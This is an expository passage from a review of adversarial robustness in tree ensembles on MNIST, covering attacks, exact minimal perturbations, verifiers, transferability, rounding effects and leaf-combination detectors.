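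The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting with an image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moving it closer to the original. It keeps a leaf tuple, which lists the leaf the image reaches in each tree. The ensemble's output is constant where the boxes of those leaves overlap, and the nearest point in this region to the original image is easy to compute pixel by pixel. The attack then checks the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree and moves to the misclassified one closest to the original. It stops when none is closer than the current one.

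Suppose the attack on the five-tree forest starts from an image with a = 100, b = 50 and c = 80, for which all five trees vote "9". The nearest point in that flat region is a = 3, b = 127, c = 102, at an ℓ∞ distance of 128 levels from the original. Switching the fourth tree's leaf allows c to rise to 127, which reduces the distance to 103. Switching the third tree's leaf then allows c to return to its original value of 230, which reduces the distance to 6 levels, the true minimum. The forest still outputs "9", by 3 votes to 2.

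A different starting image can lead to a worse result. If the attack starts from the image where only c has changed, to 102, no switch in a single tree both keeps the answer "9" and reduces the ℓ∞ distance, so the attack stops at a distance of 128 levels. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues start from 20 random images and try up to 300 random changes when the search stalls.

The leaf-tuple attack uses single-tree moves as a compromise between two simpler methods. One moves a single pixel across the edge of the current region, which is fast but often gets stuck because reaching a new leaf may require several pixels to change. The other tries every leaf of every tree, moving the image to the nearest point in each, which finds smaller changes but takes longer. On a boosted model for ten-class MNIST, without the random escapes, single-pixel moves gave an average ℓ2 change of 0.229 in 0.069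 seconds per image, the leaf-tuple attack gave 0.108 in 0.105 seconds, and the search through every leaf gave 0.081 in 2.37 seconds.

The attack is fast because only trees whose leaf boxes touch the current nearest point can bring that point closer to the original image. On ten-class MNIST, it had about 368 neighbouring tuples to consider at each step and took about 159 steps per image. It also needed an exception to the single-tree rule so that it may change all the trees that share a threshold in one move.

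### Proving that no small change exists

To get a lower bound, Chen and colleagues build a graph of the leaves that an attacker could reach. They choose a distance, such as 5 grey levels, and discard every leaf whose box is further than that from the original image. Each remaining leaf is a point in the graph, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap.

This works because if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share at least one point. Three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. A set of leaves, one from each tree, with a line between every pair is a clique. Each such clique corresponds to an image the attacker could make, and vice versa. The remaining step is to check whether any such clique has a total that gives the wrong answer.

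Listing all the cliques takes too long for a large ensemble, so Chen and colleagues calculate a limit on the total. The simplest limit is the sum of the most harmful reachable leaf values, one from each tree, ignoring whether the boxes overlap. The real total can't be worse than this, so if the sum leaves the answer unchanged, no adversarial example exists within the chosen distance; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

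The earlier example from Calzavara and colleagues shows why ignoring the overlaps can be too pessimistic. The attacker can fool either of two trees out of three, but not both at once. The simple sum counts both failures, so it can't rule out a wrong majority. A program that examines the two trees together finds that their harmful leaves don't overlap, so at most one of them can fail, which proves that the majority stays right.

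Chen and colleagues' verifier does the same on a larger scale. It divides the trees into small groups, lists the cliques within each group, and treats each clique as a single leaf whose value is the sum of its members. It then recalculates the limit, and can merge the groups again to tighten it further. Merging everything into one group would give the exact answer, but the user can stop at any stage and still have a valid bound. The verifier repeats this process in a ten-step binary search for the largest distance it can prove safe. With ten digit classes, it compares the right class with each of the other nine and keeps the smallest bound.

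On a naturally trained boosted model for MNIST 2-6, Chen and colleagues' average lower bound was 81% of the exact minimum. Their verifier took 0.585 seconds per image, compared with 23.0 seconds for the exact method. For ten-class MNIST they report a ratio of 1.00, but this is less certain because they ran the verifier on 500 images and the exact method on only 50. The ratio calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same kind of comparison is about 0.79.

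A verifier and an attack can together narrow down the smallest change without the exact method, because the verifier gives a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the MNIST 2-6 boosted model, the average lower bound was 82% of the exact minimum, and the average change found by the leaf-tuple attack was 149% of it. Together they took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with 28.7 seconds for the exact solver.

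The verifier also works for boxes of other shapes. Chen and colleagues let one pixel take any value while all the others stayed fixed, and repeated this for every pixel in a digit image. The resulting maps show which pixels can change a tree's prediction on their own.

### How weak searches mislead

The size of the changes an attack finds depends on the attack as well as on the model. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on a naturally trained boosted model for ten-class MNIST and compared the average ℓ∞ change with the exact average:

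| Search | Average change, as a multiple of the exact average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| RBA-Appr | 70 | 4.11 |
| Sign-OPT | 13.93 | 3.70 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 28.7 |
| Cube | 4.00 | 4.42 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Exact method | 1 | 375 |

RBA-Appr searches only the regions that contain training images of other classes. It does badly under ℓ∞ because two real digits nearly always differ by almost the full brightness scale at some pixel. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use only the predicted class, and test many nearby images to find a shorter route to the boundary between classes. HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and the paper's text gives 1.8 seconds while its table gives 28.7. Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube randomly shifts the values of a few pixels to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the changes that reduce the ensemble's support for the correct class.

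Someone who used only Sign-OPT would conclude that the model withstands changes of about 50 grey levels, but the true average minimum is between 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues explain that such methods get stuck because the boundary of a tree ensemble is full of corners. Reaching a corner closer to the original image may require first moving farther from that image, which an attack that accepts only improvements cannot do.

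The multiples are approximate because the attacks were run on 500 images and the exact method on 50. Chen and colleagues' average from the exact method, also for 50 images, was about a fifth lower, and using it as the baseline would make the leaf-tuple attack's multiple about 2.6. The attacks differ too much for this to change their order.

Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between models. On a robustly trained version of the ten-class model, Sign-OPT's changes were only 1.9 times the exact minimum on average. Robust training made the average exact minimum about 19 times larger, but it made the average change found by Sign-OPT only 2.6 times larger.

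For random forests, the gap between the attacks and the exact minimum is smaller. On a ten-class forest, the average ℓ∞ change was 1.11 times the minimum for the leaf-tuple attack and about 1.9 times for Cube. On an MNIST 2-6 forest, the ratios were 1.07 and 1.12. The exact method was also much faster on these forests, taking 21.4 seconds per image for ten classes and a third of a second for two, so there is less need to rely on attacks. But the forests were shallow, with at most eight questions on a path, and the ten-class one classified only 90.7% of test images correctly. Deeper and more accurate forests may take longer to solve.

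### Repeated attacks and counting

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents Veritas, a tool that builds on these methods. It uses a heuristic search to explore the graph of overlapping leaf boxes. A user can stop the search at any time and get both an upper and a lower bound, whereas Chen and colleagues' verifier gives only one bound.

Researchers often need adversarial examples for thousands of images against the same model, and the methods above start from scratch for each image. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the fact that successful changes to different images tend to involve the same few features. For a random forest on MNIST, restricting the exact method to 11.1% of the pixels cut the total time from 2.7 hours to 16.2 minutes, but missed 8.7% of the adversarial examples. Running the full search whenever the restricted one failed avoided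 these misses and took 27.4 minutes.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure how common such weaknesses are across all possible inputs, whereas the earlier methods examine one image at a time. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and their method counts the sensitive ones. The user selects one or more features, and a box is sensitive if changing only those features, across a limited number of thresholds, can move the output by more than a chosen amount. In their small example with two trees, two of the nine boxes are sensitive.

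Their program, XCount, splits the problem into parts and estimates the total by sampling. The user can set the permitted error and the probability of exceeding it. Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, including MNIST, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. XCount solved 1,552 of them within half an hour each, and the next best program solved 721. XCount completed fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest MNIST model in the tests had 4,597 thresholds.

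In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) instead estimate what share of inputs is vulnerable. They count only inputs that the model classifies with at least a chosen confidence, and their program gives upper and lower bounds on this share that tighten as it runs. They designed it for tables of data about people, such as loan applications.

Both kinds of count would be hard to interpret for digits. Nearly all possible settings of 784 pixels look like noise, so a model could have many sensitive boxes but few adversarial examples near real digits, or the reverse.

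## How small are the changes that flip a digit's predicted class?

The smallest change that flips the predicted class averages 2.3 grey levels under the ℓ∞ norm for one random forest that recognises all ten digits, and 31 for another that only tells 2s from 6s. Both averages are computed from exact minima. Most of these measurements date from 2019 and 2020.

### Exact minima for forests and boosted trees

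Zhang and colleagues computed average minimal perturbations for two forests and two boosted models, all naturally trained. The boosted models' accuracies are the ones Chen and colleagues report for models of the same design.

| Model | Accuracy | Images | ℓ∞ minimum | ℓ2 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, ten digits | 90.7% | 100 | 0.009 (2.3 levels) | 0.018 (4.6 levels) |
| Forest, MNIST 2-6 | 96.3% | 100 | 0.121 (31 levels) | 0.194 (49 levels) |
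| Boosted trees, ten digits | 98.0% | 50 for ℓ∞, 500 for ℓ2 | 0.014 (3.6 levels) | 0.043 (11 levels) |
| Boosted trees, MNIST 2-6 | 99.8% | 500 | 0.065 (17 levels) | 0.183 (47 levels) |

An ℓ2 size of 4.6 levels could mean that one pixel changes by 4.6 levels, four pixels change by 2.3 levels each, or about 21 pixels change by one level each. In the ℓ2-smallest alteration of any image, the most-changed pixel must change by at least the ℓ∞ minimum and at most the ℓ2 minimum. For the ten-digit forest, these minimums average 2.3 and 4.6 levels, so that pixel's average change lies between those values if both averages cover the same 100 images.

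On average, the smallest change that flips the forest's prediction is less than the error in a good copy of the image. The median ℓ2 error in Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed digits was 0.034, almost twice that average, though accidental errors like these will rarely be in the most damaging direction.

The changed images also stay far closer to the original than to any other real digit. On the ten-digit boosted model, changes made by RBA-Appr, which searches around training images of other classes, averaged 5.38 under ℓ2, 125 times the exact minimum. Under ℓ1, the smallest change that flipped this model's prediction averaged 0.207 over 50 images. That is 53 grey levels in total across the whole image, about a fifth of the change needed to turn one pixel from white to black.

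The ten-digit forest is only 90.7% accurate, slightly above the 88% of the simple linear classifier in LeCun and colleagues' list. Its trees have at most eight splits on a path, and Zhang and colleagues list 400 trees. They probably mean 200 for each digit, because for the boosted model they count only the trees of the two digits that compete on a given image. A forest with deeper trees might need larger changes to flip its predictions, but the exact results don't include such a forest.

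The MNIST 2-6 figures are better supported. Chen and colleagues trained a different forest for this task, giving each tree half of the images and half of the pixels. It was more accurate, at 98.3%, and its exact minimum change also averaged 0.121 over 100 images. The average for their boosted model was 0.064, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' 0.065.

Neither type of ensemble is consistently more fragile. The minimum ℓ∞ change that flips the predicted class is smaller for the forest when the models classify all ten digits, but smaller for the boosted model when they only distinguish 2s from 6s.

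### Why ten digits and two digits differ so much

The smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the predicted class is about 13 times as large for the forest that distinguishes only 2s from 6s as for the forest that classifies all ten digits. For boosted trees, it is 4.6 times as large.

Part of the explanation is probably the number of wrong answers available. An image of a 2 in the two-class task has to become a "6". In the ten-class task it can become any of nine other digits, and the minimal perturbation is the smallest of the nine distances:

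$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq c(x)} r_j(x),$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the smallest change that makes the forest answer $j$. Even if the nine distances were all similar on average, the smallest of them would usually be below that average. They are unlikely to be similar, since a 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7 than like a 6.

Low accuracy could also matter. A forest that often gets digits wrong probably gets many others only just right, so a few changed trees are enough to tip the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation. The ten-digit boosted model is 98.0% accurate, and its minimum is still far below that of the two-class model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a forest of the same listed size and depth on Fashion-MNIST, the ten-class set of clothing images. It was less accurate than the digit forest, at 82.3%, yet its average ℓ∞ minimum was 0.032, more than three times as large. (Clothing images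 contain more mid-grey pixels than digits do, which may spread the thresholds out.)

The models also differ in shape. The 2-6 forest has 1,000 trees with at most four questions on a path, so it compares an image with at most 4,000 thresholds. The ten-digit forest is listed as having 400 trees with at most eight questions on a path, for a maximum of 3,200. These totals are too similar to explain a thirteenfold gap. But if there are really 200 trees for each of the ten digits, the maximum rises to 16,000, and an attacker can pick whichever rival digit is easiest to reach.

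None of these experiments varies only the number of classes. A direct test would train two-class forests of equal size for all 45 pairs of digits and compare the smallest changes that flip their predictions with those for a ten-digit forest. Until then, results for one pair are a poor guide to digit recognition in general. The same caution applies to later work, because 2s and 6s have become a standard test for tree ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues, for example, used this pair in 2023 to evaluate their verifier.

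### Pictured examples and the spread behind the averages

Chen and colleagues show several altered digits that fool a boosted tree model, which classifies all ten digits and has 200 trees per digit. They describe the changes as imperceptible noise but did not test this on other viewers. Their attack picks a direction, measures how far the image can move that way before the predicted class changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance.

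Over 5,000 test images, the changes averaged 0.072, or 18 grey levels. That is about five times the exact average for a model of the same design, so the printed digits probably show larger changes than are needed to flip the predicted class.

The average change the attack found also grew with the number of trees. With the first 20 trees per digit, the model was 96.6% accurate and the average change was 0.033; with all 200, these rose to 98.0% and 0.072. This suggests that more trees made the model harder to fool, but the figures are upper bounds on the smallest change needed, and the attack may have been worse at finding small changes for the larger model. On a dataset of forest cover types, adding trees reduced the average from 0.066 to 0.055.

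Andriushchenko and Hein print the size of the change beside each altered digit, which gives a better idea of how much images differ. For a naturally trained boosted model that tells 1s from 5s, the seven sizes are:

| Size of change (ℓ∞) | In grey levels | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.008 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 96 | 1 |
| 0.504 | 129 | 1 |

The average change is 0.13, or 33 levels, but five of the seven images need only one or two levels, and the other two need around a hundred or more. These small changes also show that having only two classes doesn't make a model robust. In the pictures for the 2-6 model, four of the changes are 0.020, or 5 levels, and another is 0.059, or 15 levels.

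The two largest changes may be overestimates. Andriushchenko and Hein found all of these changes with their Cube attack and a binary search for a smaller size, and they suspect that some of the larger ones are artefacts of the attack. This is plausible given their other results. With changes of up to 0.3 allowed, a run of the attack left the 1-5 model wrong on 59.1% of the test images, while the exact method showed that 90.7% were vulnerable, so the attack missed almost a third of the test images.

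Still, some images are hard to change. The exact method shows that 9.3% of the test images for the 1-5 model withstand every change of up to 0.3, or about 76 levels. For the 2-6 model, the share is 10.4%. The two models have error rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, and both have at most four questions on a path. The share depends on the model as well as on the digits. For 2s and 6s, no test images withstand such changes when paths have at most two questions, and 4.9% do when paths have up to eight.

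A minority of images that need large changes can raise the average considerably. If a tenth of the images need changes above 0.3, they alone add at least 0.03 to it. The average for Zhang and colleagues' boosted model for 2s and 6s is 0.065, but most images may need much smaller changes than that.

Because the size of a change can't be negative, the ten-digit forest's low average limits how many images can need a large one. At least half of the 100 images must have a minimum below about 4.6 levels, which is twice the average, and at most ten can have a minimum of 23 levels or more. With only 100 images, the average could differ somewhat from that of the full test set.

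### Digits that change with one grey level

Another way to measure fragility is to fix the size of the change and count the images whose predicted class it can flip. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, did this for changes of one grey level. They pooled all 70,000 MNIST images, trained on 85% and tested on the remaining 10,500. They built the random forests with scikit-learn and the boosted trees with CatBoost.

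Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, VoTE, follows every combination of paths that an image in the permitted range could take through the trees. This becomes impractical when all 784 pixels may vary. Even with five trees, VoTE had not finished listing the regions of the full input space after 72 hours. They therefore let only the pixels in a 5-by-5 square change, and moved this window across the whole image one pixel at a time. An image counts as stable if no permitted change within any window leads to a wrong answer.

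| Ensemble | Most questions on a path | Accuracy | Stable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees | 10 | 94.2% | 74.8% |
| Forest, 25 trees | 15 | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Forest, 25 trees | 20 | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| Boosted, 75 trees | 5 | 94.5% | 60.9% |
| Boosted, 300 trees | 5 | 95.7% | 68.6% |
| Boosted, 25 trees | 10 | 94.9% | 65.8% |
| Boosted, 100 trees | 10 | 96.3% | 78.8% |

Images that an ensemble already misclassifies presumably count as unstable. If so, subtracting the stable share from the accuracy gives the share of images that the ensemble classifies correctly but that a one-level change can cause it to misclassify. This share ranges from 12% to 19% of the test images for the six forests and from 17% to 34% for the six boosted models.

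The true shares are probably higher for an attacker who can alter the whole image by one level, because the window excludes any change that combines distant pixels. The exact range VoTE checked is also in some doubt. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani count two possible values for each pixel, but a grey pixel that can stay the same, rise or fall by one level has three.

One figure in the paper shows about the smallest change possible on a digit image. Changing a single pixel by one grey level makes an ensemble of 25 trees, each at most ten splits deep, misclassify the digit. The pixel is circled and coloured red because the change is too small to see. The paper describes this as one of many such cases.

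These forests are all more accurate than Zhang and colleagues' ten-digit forest, so the weakness isn't confined to poor classifiers. They are also much smaller. In a forest of 20 or 25 trees, a few changed votes affect the result more than they would among hundreds, so the figures can't be applied directly to larger forests.

Forests with up to 15 or 20 questions on a path were clearly more stable than those with up to ten. Deeper trees may end in leaves that favour one digit more strongly, which would give the forest a wider margin. But in the same authors' other experiment, on predicting collisions between two vehicles, forests with deeper trees were less stable. When each input could change by up to 5%, the stable share for forests of 25 trees fell from 50.3% to 29.6% as the maximum depth rose from 10 to 20.

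Boosted models were less stable than forests in most of these comparisons. The most accurate boosted model was 78.8% stable, and the most accurate forest was 83.7% stable. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-digit results, the forest was more fragile than the boosted model. This may be because their boosted model was far more accurate than their forest, while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's best models were about equally accurate.

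Later verifiers can handle larger ensembles. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes Silva, Ranzato and Zanella's tool, which tracks the range of values each pixel can take as an image passes through the trees. For trees that test one pixel at a time, Silva never labels an unstable image stable, and in principle it can determine whether any given image is stable. In tests on MNIST ensembles of up to 150 trees with a depth of 10, it was generally faster than VoTE.

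### A forest whose changes redraw the digit

In one study, the changes that fooled a forest look much more like what a person would draw. Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, trained a forest of 200 trees on 11,982 images to tell 3s from 8s, and tested it on 1,984. Its F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98. To turn an "8" into a "3", their method lightened part of the strokes on the left side of the digit. To turn a "3" into an "8", it partly filled in the gaps. Many pixels changed by more than 0.2, or 51 grey levels.

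Chapman-Rounds and colleagues call these changes minimal, and they use them to explain the forest's decisions. But their method doesn't search the forest itself. It first trains a neural network, called the surrogate, to imitate the forest, which it does on 98.3% of the test images. A second network then learns to produce a change for any image it receives. For an image $x$, its training tries to make the following quantity small:

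$$-\log s(x + g(x)) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x)\rVert_2.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the change, $s$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the other digit, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the size of the change. The first term falls as $s$ rises, and the second term penalises large changes.

This balance doesn't produce the smallest change that flips the answer, because the first term still rewards a larger change after the surrogate has switched to the wrong digit. In the printed example of an 8, the surrogate's probability for the correct digit falls from 99% to practically zero, when just below 50% would have been enough. In the example of a 3, its probability for "8" rises from practically zero to 89%. Both changes are therefore larger than needed to flip even the surrogate's prediction.

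The surrogate also hides the forest's weak points, because it is a smooth function trained to match the forest's outputs on ordinary digits. That training does little to make it reproduce the narrow steps where a change of a few levels alters the vote. The second network must produce changes for thousands of images, so it tends to learn what generally separates 3s from 8s, whereas the exact method searches for a change that works on one particular image.

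The printed changes fool the real forest, so they are valid upper bounds on the smallest change that would. They also show that the forest responds to the strokes that distinguish the two digits, as its accuracy would suggest. But much smaller changes elsewhere in the same images might also fool it. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues did not compute exact minima for this forest, so it is unknown how much of the redrawing is necessary.

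## Do the altered images survive rounding, noise or a different model?

An adversarial example of minimal size lies just past a decision boundary, so a small further change can undo it. The five-tree forest classifies the altered image with a = 3 and b = 127 as "9" by 3 votes to 2. If a falls by one level or b rises by one, the forest answers "4" again. If each pixel shifts at random by −1, 0 or +1 level, the forest answers "4" for the altered image in five cases out of nine, and its answer for the original never changes.

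An attacker can prevent this by moving the pixel values further past the thresholds. With a = 6 and b = 124, no shift of up to 3 levels per pixel brings back the "4", and the largest change to any pixel grows only from 6 levels to 9.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Image files store grey levels as whole numbers, but the exact method and many attacks treat a pixel as a continuous number. Whether their altered images survive rounding depends on where the thresholds lie. The midpoint rule can put a threshold between two grey levels or exactly on one. For example, training values of 2 and 3 give a threshold of 2.5, while values of 2 and 4 give a threshold of 3.

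Rounding to the nearest level can't move a pixel across a threshold halfway between two levels, unless the pixel is exactly on the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, for example, 2.6 becomes 3 and 2.4 becomes 2. But the smallest fractional change ends exactly on the threshold. For the five-tree forest, it gives a = 2.5 and b = 127.5. Many programs round halves to the nearest even number, which gives 2 and 128, and both trees go back to voting "4". Using 3 and 127 instead fixes this but changes each value by another half level.

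Thresholds on whole levels cause more trouble. If a tree tests whether a pixel is below 3 and an attack lowers that pixel from 5 to 2.9, rounding returns it to 3 and undoes the attack. The attack has to lower the pixel to 2. In some cases, no whole level may work. If one tree splits a pixel at 2.5 and another at 3, values between the two reach a combination of leaves that no stored image can reach.

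The smallest change using only whole levels is never smaller than the smallest change when fractions are allowed. Where the same box contains a whole level, moving to it adds at most one level at any pixel, so an average minimum of 2.3 levels, as for the ten-digit forest, would still be invisible. The exact method can also search whole levels directly. Its distance formula must then use the nearest whole level within each range between thresholds, and a constraint must exclude ranges that contain no whole level.

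Coarser rounding has less predictable effects. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes the change from 0 to 3, but it enlarges the change from 133 to 127 into a change from full ink to blank paper.

### Random noise and even brightening

A random change of the same size is much less likely to fool the five-tree forest. If each pixel shifts by a random whole number of levels between −6 and +6, the forest's answer changes only when pixel a rises by at least 3 and pixel b falls by exactly 6. The chance of both is 4/13 × 1/13, or about 2.4%.

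Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, compared random and adversarial changes on eight datasets, including the 2s and 4s of MNIST. In each of five rounds, they took 100 correctly classified test examples and made an adversarial and a random version of each, with the same number of changed features and the same largest change. The adversarial changes sent the examples to new leaves in far more trees than the random changes did. The difference was smallest on a dataset with only five features, where a random change easily alters a feature that many trees use.

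This experiment counts leaves, though, not wrong answers, and its random change alters no more pixels than the adversarial one. Noise on all 784 pixels could do more damage, because many pixels are blank and many thresholds lie just above 0. Random noise raises about half of the blank pixels and leaves the rest at 0.

In the earlier forest, 62 of 100 trees vote "2", so thirteen have to switch to change the forest's answer. Suppose 20 of those 62 trees would each switch if a different blank pixel rose by one level. An attacker can raise all 20 pixels and change the answer. Noise raises each pixel with a probability of one half, so the chance that at least thirteen rise is 13%. With 40 such trees instead of 20, the chance is 99%, and noise is almost as likely as an attack to change the answer. Szegedy and colleagues' finding that a neural network withstood fairly strong noise therefore can't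 be assumed to hold for forests.

Raising every pixel value by one grey level moves all the blank pixels from 0 to 1, across every threshold between those levels that is applied to them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found such a threshold in a forest that tells 8s from 9s. One question led to "8" if a pixel was above 0.002 and to "9" otherwise. That threshold is about half a grey level, so raising the pixel from level 0 to level 1 switches this question from "9" to "8". The researchers write that training picks thresholds from the values in the data, but 0.002 fits the midpoint between levels 0 and 1 better.

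The effect on the whole forest depends on whether these questions favor the same digit. An 8 resembles a 9 with an extra stroke at the lower left, so faint ink everywhere would probably turn 9s into 8s more often than the reverse. Lowering every value by one level affects the opposite end of the scale. Blank pixels stay at 0, and fully inked ones fall from 255 to 254, which matters only for thresholds between those two values.

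Worst-case proofs also cover noise and brightening. If a verifier proves that no change of up to one level per pixel alters the answer on an image, then neither noise of up to one level nor shifting every pixel equally by one level can alter it.

### From narrow mistakes to confident ones

Devos and colleagues tested how confidence changes as an attack goes further past the boundary. For each dataset they made three sets of adversarial examples under ℓ∞. The first set contained the nearest possible examples, and the other two allowed changes of up to two and five times the median size in the first. Each digit model had 50 trees with at most five questions on a path. The boosted model was 99% accurate and the forest was 98% accurate.

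The nearest examples received predicted probabilities close to 0.5, as one would expect just past a boundary. At five times the median size, XGBoost was very confident in its wrong answers. Devos and colleagues call these changes tiny, and say that in their pictures of 4s the affected pixels are hard to make out. This may be generous. Their table gives a median of 0.032 for XGBoost on these digits, so the largest set allowed changes of up to 0.16, or 41 levels. (The table gives a smaller median for the forest, 0.0098, which fits badly with their remark that XGBoost needed the smallest changes overall.)

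The way boosted trees add up their scores helps explain this confidence. XGBoost normally converts a two-class total $F$ into a probability with

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

Boosted trees add up their leaf scores and convert the total to a probability, so a total of 0.1 gives 0.52 and a total of 4 gives 0.98. A slightly larger change to the image crosses more thresholds, and a few leaves with large scores can raise the total from 0.1 to 4. A random forest averages its trees instead, so it reaches 98% only if nearly all of them favour the wrong digit. Consistent with this, most of the adversarial digits for the random forest could still be recognised by their uncertain probabilities, even when the changes were larger.

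On the five-feature dataset, the models were more confident about adversarial examples at five times the median size than about normal ones. Devos and colleagues measure uncertainty as $1 - |2p - 1|$, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. Average uncertainty was 0.017 for normal examples, 0.68 for the nearest adversarial examples and 0.008 for the larger ones. Rejecting only uncertain predictions would therefore have let the larger ones through.

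### Examples made on one model and shown to another

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was made for. Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST with five kinds of classifier: a neural network, logistic regression (a linear model), a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest margin it can find), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The tree was the easiest to fool. It misread between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which model they were made for. For images made for logistic regression, the figure was 87.42%.

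Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The neural network misread between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images from each of the five sources, including the tree. The sizes of the changes probably explain much of this gap, because the tree attack's changes were only about a tenth as large as the others.

An experiment on models without trees supports this explanation. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues altered MNIST 3s and 8s pixel by pixel and stopped as soon as the attacked model changed its answer. Fooling a linear SVM took a median of 903 steps, compared with 1,699 for an SVM with a curved boundary and 1,911 for a neural network. The images made for the linear model had little effect on the other two. A change just large enough to fool a fragile model is too small to cross a sturdier model's boundary, so the smallest changes that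 fool a forest should also transfer poorly.

An attacker can fool a decision tree without imitating it well. Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models on labels from a target model, starting with 100 digits. With the plain version of the method, a neural network matched 82% of a nearest-neighbour classifier's labels but only 63% of a decision tree's, and a logistic regression model matched 38% of the tree's. Yet images made to fool an ordinary logistic regression model, which was not trained to copy the tree, fooled the tree most of the time.

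Demontis and colleagues tested transfer to whole forests. They used 5,900 images of 8s and 9s to train two 30-tree forests, one with unlimited depth and one with a maximum depth of eight. They trained ten other models on a separate 5,900 images, attacked those models without querying the forests, and then tested the altered images on the forests. Within a given ℓ2 distance, the attacks looked for the image that the source model misclassified most confidently, because such images tend to transfer better than the misclassified images closest to the original. The ranges below cover all ten source models.

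| ℓ2 size of the change | Error of the two forests | Error of two neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1–2% |
| 1 | 43–54% | 3–14% |
| 2 | 47–57% | 8–69% |
| 5 | 51–78% | 50–100% |

A change of size 1, spread evenly over the image, would alter each pixel by about 9 levels. Demontis and colleagues attribute the forests' failure to thresholds like the one at 0.002. Their attack raised the pixel tested there from 0 to 0.028, about 7 levels, so this change would easily survive rounding. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel and will probably cross some threshold on every path.

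The forests' error jumps to about half at size 1 and barely changes at size 2. A forest that put every image in the same class would also be wrong about half the time, since the two classes are roughly equal in number. Demontis and colleagues don't break the errors down by digit, but the pattern would fit a forest in which faint ink in blank areas counts as evidence for one of the two digits.

The forests also failed on images that rarely fooled the model they were made for. A direct attack of size 1 on one SVM with a curved boundary produced an error of only 10%, but images made for a second such SVM, trained on the separate data, produced errors of 53% and 54% in the forests. This makes it more likely that the forests fail simply because many pixels changed, and less likely that the models share a weakness.

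Recent results on network traffic show the same pattern. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, made adversarial examples for a neural network with changes of 0.01 standard deviations per feature. The network still classified 95.5% of inputs correctly, but a forest that had been 99.98% accurate lost 73 percentage points of accuracy. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that 89% to 100% of attacks transferred between random forests and XGBoost models trained on the same traffic dataset. Only 5% to 44% transferred between models trained on two different datasets. On this evidence, replacing a forest with boosted trees offers little protection if both learn from the same data.

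Disagreement between models does offer some. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which found that trees that differ more from an attacked tree resist its adversarial examples better, also derives a limit on how much better they can do. Let $\hat f$ be the attacked tree, $f$ another tree and $S'$ the set of altered inputs. If $L$ is the share of inputs a tree gets wrong and $H$ the share on which the two trees disagree, then

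$$|L_{S'}(f) - L_{S'}(\hat f)| \le H_{S'}(f, \hat f).$$

If the attacked tree misreads all of 100 altered inputs and the other tree answers differently on 30 of them, the second tree is still wrong on at least 70. With two classes it is wrong on exactly 70, because any answer that differs from a wrong one must be right. Disagreement on the altered inputs is therefore expected to help. The more informative result is that disagreement on *unaltered* inputs, which an operator can measure before any attack, also predicted resistance.

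The paper suggests keeping several accurate but dissimilar trees and switching to another after an attack. An attacker who knows about the switch can try to fool several trees at once, but this takes more computing time and may not always be possible. The paper's experiments used small single trees on data other than digits, so we can only guess how well switching would work for forests on MNIST.

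### Unusual combinations of leaves

Devos and colleagues use a different kind of disagreement to detect adversarial examples. An ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than there are training examples. On a housing dataset with 20,600 examples and eight features, eight trees with at most five questions on a path allow 385,214 combinations. An adversarial change may fool the ensemble by producing a combination that no training example reached.

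Their detector stores the leaves that each correctly classified training example reaches. For a new input $x$, it looks only at stored examples of the class the ensemble has just predicted, and counts in how many trees the leaves differ:

$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{r} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\,[\,l_k(x) \neq l_k(r)\,].$$

Here $l_k(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$, $r$ runs over the stored examples, and the bracket equals 1 when the leaves differ. Suppose every 9 used to train the five-tree forest gets five votes for "9". The altered 4 with a = 3 and b = 127 gets three votes for "9", so its leaves differ from those of every stored 9 in two trees, and its score is 2. An ordinary 9 scores 0. If the score exceeds a chosen limit, the system declines to answer.

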